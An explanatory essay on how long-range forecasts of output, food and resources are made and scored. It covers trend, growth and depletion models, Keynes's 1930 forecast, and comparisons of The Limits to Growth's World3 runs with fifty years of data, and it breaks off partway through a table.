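# Long-range forecasts of economic output, food and resources: their track record and why they miss

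## What long-range forecasts are and how the models make them

Long-range economic forecasts predict output, food, energy, raw materials or their prices some 25 to 100 years ahead. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it concerns. Most economic forecasting looks a few quarters or years ahead. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that the vast majority of research on forecasting covers horizons under ten years, so people who need longer ones have fairly little research to guide them.

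Some institutions still need long-range forecasts. Every year, the trustees of US Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, look 75 years ahead. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* covers 2026 to 2100, long enough, according to the trustees, to include the remaining lifetime of nearly everyone now in the scheme. Assumptions about the distant future affect the deficit reported today. In 2026 the trustees lowered the birth rate they expect in the long run from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which was the largest single reason the programme's 75-year deficit rose from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable payroll.

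Climate policy relies on even longer projections. Researchers who estimate future emissions, or the damage from them, usually start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the world's development with population and GDP figures. The current figures, in *Basic Drivers* (2025) from IIASA, an applied-systems research institute in Austria, run to the end of the century. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) extends such projections to 2300. The choice of projection considerably affects the results. When *SSP economic growth projections* (2023) updated the income data in one pathway, its estimate of the social cost of carbon (the damage, in money, from one more tonne of carbon dioxide) rose by almost 30%.

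### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast is what its author expects to happen. A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, whether or not its author believes them. Scenarios are projections made from different assumptions, usually without probabilities. One of them is often a reference run, also called a "standard run", "baseline" or "business as usual", in which past trends and existing policies continue. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), the UN climate panel's glossary, makes much the same distinctions and describes projections as resting on assumptions "that may or may not be realised".

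In practice, these terms are used loosely. A projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely", according to IPBES's *prediction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. The Social Security trustees publish results for three sets of assumptions and call them all projections, but the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) describes the middle set as the trustees' "best estimate". That is roughly the same as calling it "most likely", so the middle projection is a forecast. The other two, one more favourable to the programme's finances and one less favourable, are scenarios.

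The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are scenarios rather than forecasts. OECD specialists prepare GDP paths for them, which Dellink, Atarody and colleagues describe in a conference draft, *Updating the economic drivers in the SSPs*. They warn readers against taking the figures as predictions, and regard the gaps between pathways as more informative than the level of any one. *Prosperity within limits* (2026) is even further from a forecast. Its scenarios have every country reaching the same GDP per head by 2100, in order to find the conditions under which such a world could keep warming below 2°C, and this doesn't require equality to be likely.

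When a projection fails, its author can always reply that the assumptions did not hold. Sometimes that reply is sufficient. It is much weaker if the author chose one model run as the reference and based policy advice on it, because readers then had good reason to plan on that run.

### From assumptions to numbers

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which assumes that past trends will continue. In the plainest version, Lunsford and West use the average growth rate over all the years on record as their forecast of average growth over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They average growth rates because the level of GDP has no stable average to return to. For interest rates, which drift rather than return to a fixed average, they forecast that the latest value will persist. Almost all the judgement in a forecast based on average growth is in choosing the period. According to the Social Security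 Administration, US output per hour worked grew by 1.78% a year from 1959 to 2024, but by 2.64% from 1969 to 1973 and only 1.06% from 1973 to 1979. Because trend extrapolation doesn't model causes, it cannot predict a change in trend before the change appears in the data.

Growth models do contain causes, or at least components. At their centre stands a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common form is

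Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often about a third, for the weight of capital. A is total factor productivity, output per unit of all inputs combined, and its growth is the usual measure of technical change. To project output, the modeller projects each piece. In the OECD model, Dellink and colleagues build next year's capital from this year's, less wear, plus investment. Labour comes from population, the share of each age group that works, and schooling. Productivity in each country moves towards a frontier, faster where the gap is wide, while the frontier itself shifts outward. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024), in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, split labour further, into two age groups and four levels of education. All this detail can hide how much hangs on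 A. Over many decades capital tends to grow about as fast as output, and the equation then implies that output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1−α). With α at one third, productivity growth of 1% a year yields 1.5% growth in output per worker, and 0.5% yields 0.75%. The assumption about technical change is very nearly the forecast.

System-dynamics models are built from stocks and flows. A stock, such as population, changes in each time step by its inflow (births) less its outflow (deaths), and the flows depend on the other stocks. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, traces the method to Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on air-defence systems and later modelled factories and cities. Forrester's World2 model of 1970–71 had five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural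 capital and pollution. Feedback loops determine how such a model behaves. Capital produces output, and part of that output becomes more capital, which leads to further growth. But growth also uses up resources and adds pollution, which slow it down. If these effects are delayed, the stocks can overshoot a sustainable level and then fall. Forrester based some of World2's equations on data and some on intuition, and checked them by running the model from 1900 to 1970 and comparing the result with history. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a modeller can adjust many curves until the model matches seventy known years.

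A depletion model keeps just one of these stocks, a resource with an outflow and no inflow. Let S be the stock, U this year's use and g the growth rate of use. The stock then lasts

T = ln(1 + g × S/U) / g

years. Take a mineral with enough in the ground for 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, it lasts 46 years. Now suppose the stock is five times as large. The formula gives 92 years, so a fivefold error in the geology only doubles the answer. This is why exponential depletion looks so alarming and so robust. The weak points are elsewhere: use has to go on growing at the same pace right up to the last tonne, whatever the price does, and S has to be a true total. Forecasters have often put in reserves instead, the part of a deposit that is known and profitable to extract at today's prices and technology.

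Market models of food and energy use one equation for demand, which rises with population and income and falls with price, and another for supply, which rises with price and with better technology. For each product, the computer finds the price each year at which the two match. Suppose that population and income growth raise food demand by 2% a year at unchanged prices, while better yields raise supply by 1.5%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.4% and raises supply by 0.3%. The real price (adjusted for general inflation) must then rise by about 0.7% a year to close the gap, which makes food about 24% more expensive after 30 years. If better yields instead raise supply by 2.5% a year, the price falls at about the same rate and ends roughly 19% lower, so one percentage point of yield growth turns a forecast of scarcity into one of plenty. Energy models work in a similar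 way, but the modeller must also specify how far users switch between fuels. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative prices change.

Modellers often chain these methods together, so an assumption in one model can look like a result in the next. GCAM, a model of energy and land use, takes its GDP, population and labour force from the SSPs, according to *Core Model Proposal #399* (2025) from PNNL, the US laboratory that maintains the model. DICE, a well-known model of climate and the economy, has its own production function, but *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) chooses total factor productivity so that DICE's GDP reproduces the SSP figures. This is a sensible way to compare climate outcomes across pathways, but it adds no evidence about growth. Three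 such studies with the same GDP path would therefore contain only one growth projection.

### Why distance matters

An error in a growth rate compounds. If the forecast annual rate is f and the actual rate is a, after h years the forecast level is ((1 + f)/(1 + a))^h times the actual level. If a forecaster expects growth of 3% a year and actual growth is 2%, the forecast level is about 10% too high after 10 years, 28% after 25 and 63% after 50. After 75 years, the trustees' horizon, it is more than double the actual level.

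Errors of that size in the rate are easy to make. A forecaster who took the 2.64% productivity growth of 1969–1973 as normal and projected it forward from 1974 would have overestimated US output per hour by about 66% after fifty years, because growth actually averaged 1.60%. Four years is far too short a base, but averages over longer periods differ too, and nobody knows beforehand which of them future growth will resemble. Even the narrow range of rates in the trustees' scenarios leads to widely different levels of output. The scenarios assume long-run productivity growth of 1.93%, 1.63% and 1.33% a year. Over the 65 years to which these rates apply, output per hour multiplies by about 3.5, 2.9 and 2.4 respectively. Judging whether that spread is wide enough would require a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and the three scenarios have no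 such probability attached.

Compounding also means that the same forecast can look good or bad depending on whether its author states it as a growth rate or a level of GDP. Dellink and colleagues regard their average growth rates over long periods as more robust than their GDP levels, such as a single figure for 2100.

### From Malthus to the global models

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus based his argument on compounding in 1798. In *An Essay on The Principle of Population*, he wrote that population, when unchecked, grows in a geometrical ratio and subsistence only in an arithmetical one. If population doubles every 25 years while food gains a fixed amount equal to its starting level, then after 225 years there are 512 times as many people and 10 times as much food. This was a projection of what would happen without checks, and Malthus used it to argue that checks must always be at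 work. It was a very poor guide to how much food production could grow. World population has since grown about eightfold, and food supply has more than kept up. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons applied the same arithmetic to British coal, but was more careful about what running out means. In *The Coal Question*, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and warned instead that coal would become expensive. Britain then burned about 93 million tons a year, and Jevons expected rising mining costs to make production decline within a century at most and to damage British industry. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011), a retrospective on a site devoted to resource limits, credits him with foreseeing the decline of British coal, though the harm was smaller than he had feared. Oil and gas replaced coal in many uses. The book also had a graph that extended consumption at its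 past rate of growth. According to its caption, which The Victorian Web reproduces, the curve shows "the impossibility of a long continuance of that progress". Royal commissions appointed in 1866 and 1901 nevertheless read the figures as a prediction, and faulted Jevons when actual consumption fell short.

The next wave of forecasts came with the computer. Until about 1970 most long-range forecasts were optimistic, according to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter in a 1982 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The most influential, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, extended postwar trends exponentially into a "surprise-free" future. Then the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, academics and officials formed in 1968, paid for an MIT team to enlarge Forrester's model into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Other models followed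 within a few years. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel divided the world into ten regions and, by their own count, used over 100,000 equations where World3 had about 200. A group at the Bariloche foundation in Argentina built an openly normative model, a study of what should happen, to find how each region could meet basic needs soonest. For the United Nations, Wassily Leontief's team traced the flows between 45 economic sectors in 15 regions. The extra detail did little to settle the argument, because the modelers had started from different assumptions. World3 allowed no substitution of technology for resources, while the Bariloche team assumed unlimited resources at constant cost. Leontief's team solved their equations for 1980, 1990 and 2000, all of which have now passed.

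## How to score a forecast whose date has arrived

The dates in most forecasts from the 1970s have now passed, so they can be compared with events. The arithmetic is easy, and most arguments about old forecasts concern the choices that come before it: which sentence to score, which statistics to compare it with, and how to treat conditions that did not hold. Scorers who make these choices before looking up the outcome are less likely to choose whatever favours the verdict they want. A reasonable order of work is as follows.

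1. Go back to the original text and write down what the author expected, for which places, by what date and on what conditions. Later quotations often drop the conditions.
2. Pick the published statistics closest to the author's words. Where several series fit about equally well, score the forecast against each, since the choice can change the verdict. Use multiples of a base year rather than amounts of money, because statisticians revise old figures and change the prices they use.
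3. Decide whether to score levels or growth rates. Someone who built power stations for a forecast level of demand cares about the level, while growth rates are better for comparing forecasts with different horizons. If F is the forecast level, A the actual level and h the horizon in years, then ln(F/A)/h is roughly the error in the annual growth rate.
4. Compute the percentage error, 100 × (F − A)/A. For a set of forecasts, the average of these errors is the bias, and the average ignoring signs is the typical size of a miss. Errors of +30% and −30% give no bias but a typical miss of 30%, so errors that cancel between regions can flatter a world total. Over long horizons it is safer to average ln(F/A). A forecast of double the outcome has an error of +100% and a forecast of half the outcome only −50%, although the two are equally far out in growth rates.
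5. If the author gave a range, check whether it held the outcome, and how wide it was. One range cannot establish calibration, which takes many ranges with stated probabilities.
6. Compare the forecast with a naive benchmark that uses only data available at the time. A common measure is skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the benchmark), ignoring signs. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the benchmark, and negative for a worse one.
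7. Ask what rival forecasts would have predicted. If they all expected much the same outcome, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them, a problem that matters especially for World3.

### Keynes's forecast of living standards

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued against pessimists who believed that the rapid rise in living standards was over. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be "between four and eight times as high as it is to-day", which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. The forecast is for 2030, so a score today is provisional, but about 95 of the hundred years have passed.

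Keynes's essay also says that humanity might solve the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century if there are no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition was met, since the Second World War followed within ten years and the US population has grown 2.8 times. The forecast of a fourfold to eightfold rise in output comes earlier in the essay, without these conditions, so their failure would not have excused a miss. That forecast turned out to be correct.

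Keynes did not list the progressive countries. Choosing ones that later grew well would bias the test, so it is fairer to use Britain and the United States, which the essay discusses most. Keynes also did not define "standard of life". GDP per head is the obvious first choice. For the United States, one can divide the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* by its *Population* series. In 2025 the result was 7.9 times its 1930 level but only 7.1 times its 1929 level, because the Depression had already cut output per head by nearly a tenth in 1930. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, uses 1929, which seems the better base because it is the last year for which Keynes could have had data.

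Crafts (2021), *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British GDP per head in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. The World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United Kingdom* shows a further 12% rise by 2024, which brings the multiple to about 5.8. The early part of this series is uncertain, as the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* mention doubts about British price data for 1908 to 1950.

Britain is well inside Keynes's range. Steady growth at his rates would have raised its output per head to between 3.6 and 6.9 times the 1931 level by 2024. The United States is near the upper edge, and whether it lands above or below that edge depends on the base year. If US output per head keeps growing at about 1.3% a year, its average rate since 2007, then in 2030 it will be about 7.6 times its 1929 level and 8.4 times its 1930 level.

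Keynes gave a range, but calculating a percentage error requires a single number. The geometric middle of his range is 5.7 times, or 1.75% a year. His essay also provides a benchmark. Keynes thought that the average standard of life in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age. If that took from 1700 to 1930, growth averaged 0.6% a year, and a naive forecast extending that rate would put living standards a century later at 1.8 times their 1930 level. The table applies both rates up to the latest year with data, and adds the working week, discussed below.

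| | Keynes's path | Outcome | Error | Naive forecast | Error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British GDP per head, 2024 (1931 = 1) | 5.0 | 5.8 | −13% | 1.8 | −70% | 0.81 |
| US GDP per head, 2025 (1929 = 1) | 5.3 | 7.1 | −26% | 1.8 | −75% | 0.65 |
| US working week, 2012 (hours) | 18 | 38.5 | −52% | 34 | −11% | −3.8 |

For output, this is a very good result over such a long horizon. The forecast growth rates were too low by only about 0.15 percentage points a year for Britain and 0.3 for the United States. But the benchmark is easy to beat, because growth had sped up well before 1930. A more recent base period could have set a harder test, but not every recent period would have. Keynes also cites a 40% rise in US factory output per head between 1919 and 1925, and extending that rate to living standards would have predicted a rise of more than 270 times. The scorer should therefore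 choose the benchmark's base period before seeing which one makes the forecast look best.

Keynes's forecast clearly beat the rival forecasts of the pessimists, who expected stagnation or decline. For a while the pessimists seemed right, since US output per head in 1933 was 29% below its 1929 level. But anyone who expected growth of 1.5% or 2% a year to continue, for whatever reason, would have scored as well as Keynes. The result therefore supports steady compound growth but does little to test Keynes's particular account of it, in which capital grows at perhaps 2% a year and technical efficiency at more than 1%.

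Other measures of the standard of life give lower multiples. In Crafts's figures, British consumption per head rose 4.7 times from 1931 to 2011, already within Keynes's range. Friedman objects that average output overstates what most American families gained, because depreciation and defence take larger shares of output than in 1929 and incomes have become less equal. At its growth rate from 1947 to 2012, median family income would multiply by just over 3.5 in a century, below Keynes's minimum. This extrapolation leaves out 1929 to 1947, when output per head rose 55%, because no median figures exist for those years. If median income kept pace with output per head in that period and then grew at Friedman's rate, it would reach a little over four times its 1929 level by 2029. On this measure, Keynes's forecast is borderline.

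### The fifteen-hour week

The essay is much better known for its forecast of working hours, which The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* calls "generally misquoted". Keynes asked readers to suppose that people would be eight times better off on average. He thought most would still want some work to be content, and suggested that sharing it out at three hours a day, or fifteen a week, might satisfy them for a long time. This is a conjecture about what people would choose at a certain income, and it is looser than the prediction about living standards. People often merge it with Keynes's separate suggestion that a quarter of the usual human effort might be enough, which applied only to farming, mining and manufacturing.

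Even read generously, the conjecture has failed so far. American output per head is close to eight times its 1929 level, so the condition nearly holds. But in Friedman's figures the average working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, then hardly changed, and was 38.5 hours in 2012. Friedman considers Keynes's forecast roughly consistent with the previous century's pattern, but that is too kind. The week had shrunk from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. A fall of the same proportion over the next century would give 32 hours in 2030, and a fall of the same number of hours would give 25. Keynes's path missed the 2012 figure by almost five times as much as the proportional trend did. Even a forecast of no change from 47 hours would have been closer than Keynes's, with an error of 22%.

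Friedman blames the miss largely on inequality, because median income growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s, at about the time the working week stopped shrinking. Inequality may well help to explain the outcome. But the forecast still failed, even if one argues that the condition never held for the typical family, because Keynes set the condition for people "on the average".

Crafts defends Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week by counting hours over a lifetime rather than a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, still well above the 780 that a fifteen-hour week implies. But men also live longer and spend more years in retirement, and a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58% more lifetime hours of leisure and housework combined than one in 1931. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have expected a rise of 53%, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement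 at 65 and the modest gains in life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s foresaw.

By this measure Keynes was too cautious, but the lifetime figures are a weak test of his forecast. He made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts had to construct one, and a scorer who can choose a new quantity after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecast look successful. The result also depends on counting housework, of which men now do much more. Leisure alone rose by 42% in Crafts's central estimate, against an implied 56.5%. The lifetime figures are good evidence that the extra free time went into retirement rather than shorter weeks.

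### Warnings that may have prevented themselves

Unlike Keynes, people who publish a warning often hope their forecast will be wrong. McCalla and Revoredo (2001) draw on this difference in *Prospects for global food security* to defend projections of food shortages. They argue that many projections describe what would happen under certain assumptions, so comparing them with events is the wrong test. A projection that turns out wrong may even have succeeded, if it prompted people to prevent the shortage. They accept that a projection can equally well miss because its model was poor.

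Some forecasts miss because people heeded the warning, but this doesn't excuse every miss. If a hit confirms the model and a miss shows that people listened, no outcome can count against the model. A warning should be exempt from scoring only if the conditions it assumed really changed. A scorer can check this by running the model with the actual conditions and seeing how much of the error disappears.

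*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero, and 10 of the 17 passed. But some modellers had assumed more or less greenhouse gas than the world went on to emit. When the paper instead compared warming per unit of forcing (the push that greenhouse gases and other human influences give to the planet's energy balance), 14 passed. This second comparison can also reveal projections that were accurate by luck. Several models from the 1970s warmed too much for a given forcing because they ignored the oceans' slow uptake of heat, but they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide. These errors offset each other, so the projected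 temperatures were about right.

The method worked badly for one 1988 scenario in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, because those conditions were too far from the real ones to allow much comparison. It also requires separating a forecast's conditions from the forecast itself. Hausfather and colleagues reason that nobody can expect climate modellers to foresee emissions, which depend on technology, population and economic growth. Economic forecasters cannot fully rely on that argument, because technology and growth are their subject.

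Suppose an agency projects that population will grow by 2% a year and food output by 1%, so that food per head falls by 26% in thirty years. In fact, population grows by 1.6% a year and output by 2%, so food per head rises by 12.5%. With the correct population growth rate, the agency would still have projected a fall of 16%. Slower population growth explains only a little over a quarter of the miss, measured in logarithms. If the warning helped to lower birth rates, it can account for at most that part of the miss. The rest comes from the assumption about output, and it counts as forecast error unless the agency clearly presented that assumption as hypothetical.

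Anyone who credits a warning for a changed condition also has to show that the warning caused the change. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a classic example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, and the glut never comes. Buck's conditions for such a case include that publication changed whether the forecast came true, and that people believed it and acted on it. Harel emphasizes that this reaction has to come from a belief in what the forecast said. Scoring a warning therefore requires finding out who read it, what they did differently and when, and whether it was enough to matter. Price responses usually fail this test because scarcity raises food prices and leads farmers to plant more, whether or not anyone has published a projection.

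Forecasts that change their own outcomes are also harder to score formally. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that the usual rules can fail to do this for such forecasts, even when the forecasts are conditional on variables that account for all of their influence on the outcome. In the wheat example, a conditional forecast would give a price for each possible area planted. Conditioning the forecast this way still makes it easier to judge afterwards, since a scorer can look up the area that farmers actually planted and use the price given for it. An author who wants a warning to be judged fairly can likewise publish results for several levels of whatever the warning is meant to change.

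### Which forecasts people remember

A reader who knows only the famous misses will underrate forecasters in general, and will overrate a person known only for having "called" a crisis. Keynes's essay is a small example. Its forecast of output has done well but few people quote it, while its mistaken forecast of a fifteen-hour week is famous. The Roots of Progress lists the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller among many others who expected very short hours.

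*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme events that happened is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when chance plays a large part. In a made-up example, two forecasters each assess 100 regions, ten of which suffer famine. Anna gives every region a 10% chance of famine and Ben gives every region 90%. Each forecast's score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting famine as 1 and no famine as 0, so lower is better. In the ten regions with famine, Ben looks far better, averaging 0.01 to Anna's 0.81. Over all 100 regions, Anna does better, averaging 0.09 to Ben's 0.73.

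The remedy is to choose forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every projection an agency published in a given period. Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature for early papers that projected both temperature and its causes, rather than starting from the ones people still talked about. They found 14 projections and added those from three IPCC reports.

Such a rule must also keep forecasts of events that have not yet happened, because leaving them out would exclude the worst misses. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) have developed a way to score forecasts of timing provisionally, by comparing the predicted date with the date of the event or of the evaluation, whichever comes first. If someone predicted in 1970 that a mineral would run out in 2000, and miners are still digging it in 2026, the forecast is off by at least 26 years.

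## Checking The Limits to Growth against fifty years of data

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Meadows, Meadows and colleagues published curves running from 1900 to 2100, deliberately omitted the vertical scales, and told readers that none of the curves was a prediction, which makes the book's accuracy hard to judge. Many critics have judged it anyway, often for claims it doesn't contain. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found books, teaching materials and a United Nations Environment Programme report claiming that it forecast a collapse by 2000, although in the reference run the collapse comes around the middle of the 21st century. Defenders of the book reply that the world has followed its curves closely for decades, which is true of several of them. How strongly this match supports a coming collapse depends on which parts of the model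 produce the collapse.

### How World3 works

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. All its quantities are world totals or averages, so the model doesn't represent individual countries or the gap between rich and poor. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, rewrote the program line by line to find out how the parts fit together. Of its roughly 150 equations, 12 update stocks and 21 set the flows into and out of them. The rest describe how one part of the model affects another, and Hayes found most of the complexity there. The program also needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which the modellers had to take from data or estimate.

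Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. In one, industry reinvests output in capital (factories and machines), as in Forrester's model. In the other, people have children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later. Capital grows exponentially as long as investment exceeds wear, and population as long as births exceed deaths. The other sectors connect the two loops. Industry supplies farms with machinery and fertiliser, and equips schools and clinics. More food and better health care lower the death rate, while rising income leads families to want fewer children after a generation or two. Industry and farming also release pollution, which eventually shortens lives and reduces harvests.

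Some of these links have much better evidence than others. The team had figures on how resource use rises with income for steel and copper, which show consumption per head climbing steeply as a country industrialises and then levelling off. They had almost no evidence on how global pollution affects life expectancy. They tried several curves, found that the choice hardly changed the overall pattern, and settled on one in which ten times as much pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times as much does a great deal.

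Resource depletion determines the outcome of the reference run. World3 treats everything from oil to building stone as a single stock that can only shrink. Meadows and colleagues assumed that the stock in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Long before it runs out, each tonne takes more capital to extract because the remaining ores are poorer and harder to reach. According to Turner, extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the original stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock is left.

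The depletion formula given earlier shows how little time this leaves. About 95% of the original stock remained in 1970. If use grows by 4% a year, the stock falls to half its original size after 44 years, in 2014, and to a quarter nine years later. The share of industrial capital used for extraction rises from 5% to 60% within a decade. Doubling the original stock delays the halfway point only until 2030.

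So much capital goes into mines and wells that too little remains to replace worn-out factories, and industrial capital starts to shrink. Agriculture shrinks too, because by then it depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Population keeps growing for a while, since a young population goes on having children and families take time to adjust, until the lack of food and health care pushes up the death rate. The book calls this sequence overshoot and collapse.

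Meadows and colleagues then removed the limits one at a time. With twice the resources, industry grows larger and releases so much pollution that deaths rise and food production falls. Adding recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter leads to the same pollution crisis. If pollution per unit of output also falls to a quarter, growth continues until the world runs out of farmland. Doubling farm yields then brings the pollution crisis back. Even with all these measures and birth control that prevents every unwanted birth, growth ends before 2100.

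These improvements fail to prevent a collapse partly because each is a single step, introduced in 1975, while industry keeps growing exponentially. At 4% a year, industrial output quadruples in about 35 years, which cancels a cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. Only the "stabilized world" runs, in which couples also choose to have two children and people limit material output, avoid a collapse.

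### Dates that have already passed

The team published the full program in 1974, so anyone can run it and read off the dates that are vague in the book. In the reference run of the 1970s, industrial output and food per head both peak in about 2015. Population peaks at about 7 billion in 2030.

The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, is easier to check because some of its projected peaks were due much sooner. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), a hostile review by a Yale economist, lists seven changes to the model, including faster loss of farmland to erosion, lower resource use per unit of output and lower birth rates. In the new reference run, food per head peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades. Industrial output per head peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year. Population grows until about 2035, then falls by more than half by 2100.

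Three United Nations bodies are the natural sources for data on the outcomes. The Population Division estimates population, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates food supply per person in kilocalories, and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) measures manufacturing output adjusted for inflation. UNIDO's 2025 progress report put manufacturing output per person at a record $1,936 in 2015 prices, according to *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*, a summary from the Shanghai university SUFE. The figure for 2015 was about $1,650.

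| Reference run | What happens in the run | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Industrial output per head peaks in about 2015 | Manufacturing per head has risen by about 17% since 2015 |
| 1970s | Food per head peaks in about 2015 | Supply has edged up further, to nearly 3,000 kilocalories a day |
| 1970s | Population peaks at about 7 billion in 2030 | Population passed 7 billion in 2011 and 8 billion in 2022 |
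| 1992 | Food per head peaks in 1994, then falls 40% in three decades | Supply has risen by about a tenth since 1994 |
| 1992 | Industrial output per head peaks around 2010, then falls 4% a year | Manufacturing per head is at a record |
| 1992 | Population grows until about 2035 | Population is still growing |

The 1992 figures for food are the worst miss. With supply per head set to 1 in 1994, the run puts it at 0.6 three decades later, while the real figure is about 1.1. The forecast is therefore 45% too low, an error of about two percentage points of growth a year. A naive forecast of no change would have been only 9% too low, so the skill score is about −4. The real figure is measured in kilocalories, which only roughly match the model's unit of food because that unit gives extra weight to meat and milk. A closer match would probably make the miss larger, because, as Turner notes, world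 meat production per head rose by about 40% between 1970 and 2000.

A fall of 4% a year from 2010 would have left industrial output per head 44% lower by 2024. Nordhaus complains that the book never clearly defines industrial output and suspects that it corresponds to gross national product. World output per head has also grown since 2010, so the run is wrong under either definition.

Population in the 1970s run is too low, although the book's gloomy reputation would suggest an overestimate. The run's peak of 7 billion would be about 18% below the roughly 8.5 billion people the United Nations expects in 2030.

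### Comparing whole curves with data

Three later works compare the model's whole curves, rather than only their peaks, with several decades of data. Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from the 1972 version: the reference run, a "comprehensive technology" run with all the technical improvements described above, and a "stabilized world" run. Leaving out earlier years was sensible because the team had tuned the model to data for 1900 to 1970.

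By 2000, the reference run was within about 5% of the data for food per head and within 15% for industrial output per head. It was also close for population, which is a success over thirty years, because extending the growth rate of around 1970, about 2% a year, would have given 6.7 billion people in 2000 instead of the actual 6.1 billion. This was partly luck, because birth and death rates were both lower than in the run and the two errors cancelled.

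The other scenarios fitted the data less well. The technology run put services per head 35% above the data when services are measured by electricity use, and 80% above when they are measured by literacy. The stabilized run put population about 25% too low. Turner concluded that the reference run fitted best, and updates in 2012 and 2014 had the same result. But the other scenarios include policies, starting in 1975, that the world never adopted on that scale, and Turner accepts that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. Their poor fit shows that the world did not carry out the book's proposed reforms, which was already widely accepted.

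In the next comparison, a different scenario fit the data best. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis, is the basis of a better-known 2021 article that the same author published under the name Gaya Herrington. The thesis uses the version of World3 from the 2004 book *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*. This version assumes faster technical progress and adds two measures, human welfare and the ecological footprint. Branderhorst compared data on ten variables with four scenarios: the reference run, a run with doubled resources, a technology run and a stabilized run.

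A scenario passed the test for a variable if its latest value was within 20% of the data, its rate of change within 50%, and its average error over the whole period within 20%. Branderhorst counted how often each scenario was the closest fit, giving a point to every scenario in a tie. The technology run got 7 points, the doubled-resources run 6, the reference run 4 and the stabilized run 3. For two variables, no scenario passed.

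These differences are too small to rank the scenarios reliably. Branderhorst warns that a few more years of data could reverse the order, because the scenarios only separate clearly after 2020. The food results are more informative. All four runs put food per head within 13% of its real level, but their rates of change differed from the real one by −162% to −230%. Any figure below −100% implies that food per head was falling in the model while it rose in the world. The levels still fit well because the model's decline had only recently begun.

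### Refitting the model

In 2023, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, by Nebel, Kling and colleagues, went further by adjusting 35 parameters of the 2004 version of the model to fit the data. A computer tried 60 values for one parameter, from half to one and a half times the starting figure, kept the best, and moved on to the next. After each full round, it searched again around the new values, until the error stopped falling.

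For each of eight data series, the error is the normalised root mean square deviation:

NRMSD = √( Σ(M − E)² / N ) ÷ ( ΣE / N )

Here M is the model's figure for a year, E is the real figure and N is the number of years. The numerator is the typical size of the model's error, and dividing it by the average of the real figures makes different series comparable. The total is a weighted average of the eight errors, with higher weights for series with more reliable data.

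| Data series | Weight | Error, reference run | Error, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial production | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per head | 0.7 | 1.059 | 1.108 |
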